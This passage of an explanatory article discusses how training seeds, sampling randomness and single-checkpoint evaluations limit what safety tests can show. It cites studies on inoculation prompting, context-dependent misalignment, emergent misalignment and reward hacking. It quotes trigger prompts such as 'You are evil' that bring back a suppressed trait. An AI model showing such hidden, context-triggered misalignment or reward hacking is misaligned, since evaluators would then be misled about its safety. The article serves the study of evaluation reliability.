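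Another approach, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and removes it when the model is used. Because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, the model is less likely to adopt it generally. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way rarely showed the unwanted trait by default, though the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly found that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, such as when a prompt looks like a coding task. An evaluation that doesn't include those contexts would miss it.

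### Training randomness and sampling randomness

A language model usually chooses its words at random according to its probabilities, so the same frozen weights can refuse a request once and comply the next time. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always chooses the most likely word. Averaging over more answers reduces the resulting variation in a model's score but, like adding test cases, does not reduce the variation between training runs. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a safety training method, samples answers five times from fixed weights because there weren't enough resources to retrain every model with several seeds. The results varied little, but the paper acknowledges that repeated sampling does not replace retraining.

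Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined both kinds of randomness. They fine-tuned two small language models on harmless instructions with five seeds each and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests the models fulfilled. Fine-tuning always made the models substantially more harmful. In the most extreme case, at a temperature of 0.7, the model from one seed fulfilled 73% of requests and the model from another fulfilled 82%.

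Part of that gap is due to chance. If five equally harmful models were each tested on 440 requests, the gap between the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 4.6 points. A nine-point gap would be rare in a single comparison, but this was the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length. The evidence that fine-tuning weakens safety is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much the seed matters.

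*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows a similar contrast in a model with 35 billion weights. Scores varied more across three fine-tuning seeds than with any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers tested. Yet all three models always reasoned in Greek, as they were trained to, and at about the same length.

### What a report on one checkpoint can support

An evaluation report on a frontier model usually covers one checkpoint, a saved set of weights. It can support claims about that checkpoint on prompts like those in the test, with the same instructions and tools. Repeated answers to one prompt are not independent cases. If evaluators sample 100 answers to each of 50 randomly chosen prompts and see no failure, they can conclude only that prompts that reliably cause failures make up less than about 6% of all the prompts they could have drawn. They cannot treat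 the answers as 5,000 independent cases and conclude that the failure rate is below 0.06%.

Results from one checkpoint can't support a claim about a training pipeline, such as that a method reduces misalignment. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, one method reduced reward hacking by 27.7 points on average, but about 20% of runs got worse. A developer with a single run could have seen either an improvement or a decline.

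The table compares three cheaper substitutes for retraining.

| Substitute | What varies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller replicas trained from scratch | All training randomness | Behaviour that appears only in larger models |
| Repeated fine-tuning of one pretrained model | Fine-tuning randomness | Effects of the pretraining seed |
| Several checkpoints from one run | The amount of training | Effects of any other seed |

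Of these approaches, only training smaller replicas repeats pretraining. Van der Wal and colleagues found that linguistic information developed along similar paths in models of different sizes, and suggest that small models can predict these trends in larger ones. But emergent misalignment is nearly absent in weaker models, while Betley and colleagues found it at a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1 and 20% in GPT-4o. Small replicas could therefore look safe for every seed without showing whether the larger model is at risk.

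Many developers can afford to fine-tune a model repeatedly, and doing so tests the stage in which they usually add safety behaviour. But every copy inherits the effects of one pretraining seed, as with BERT's gender stereotypes. These effects can matter a great deal, since the reward models that shared a pretraining seed tended to overrate the same answers.

Each checkpoint in a training run continues from the last, so checkpoints are not independent samples and agreement between them is weak evidence about other seeds. They are more useful for finding out when a behaviour appears and whether it lasts. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrains selected internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with continued training, which a developer who evaluated only the checkpoint after the first pass would have missed.
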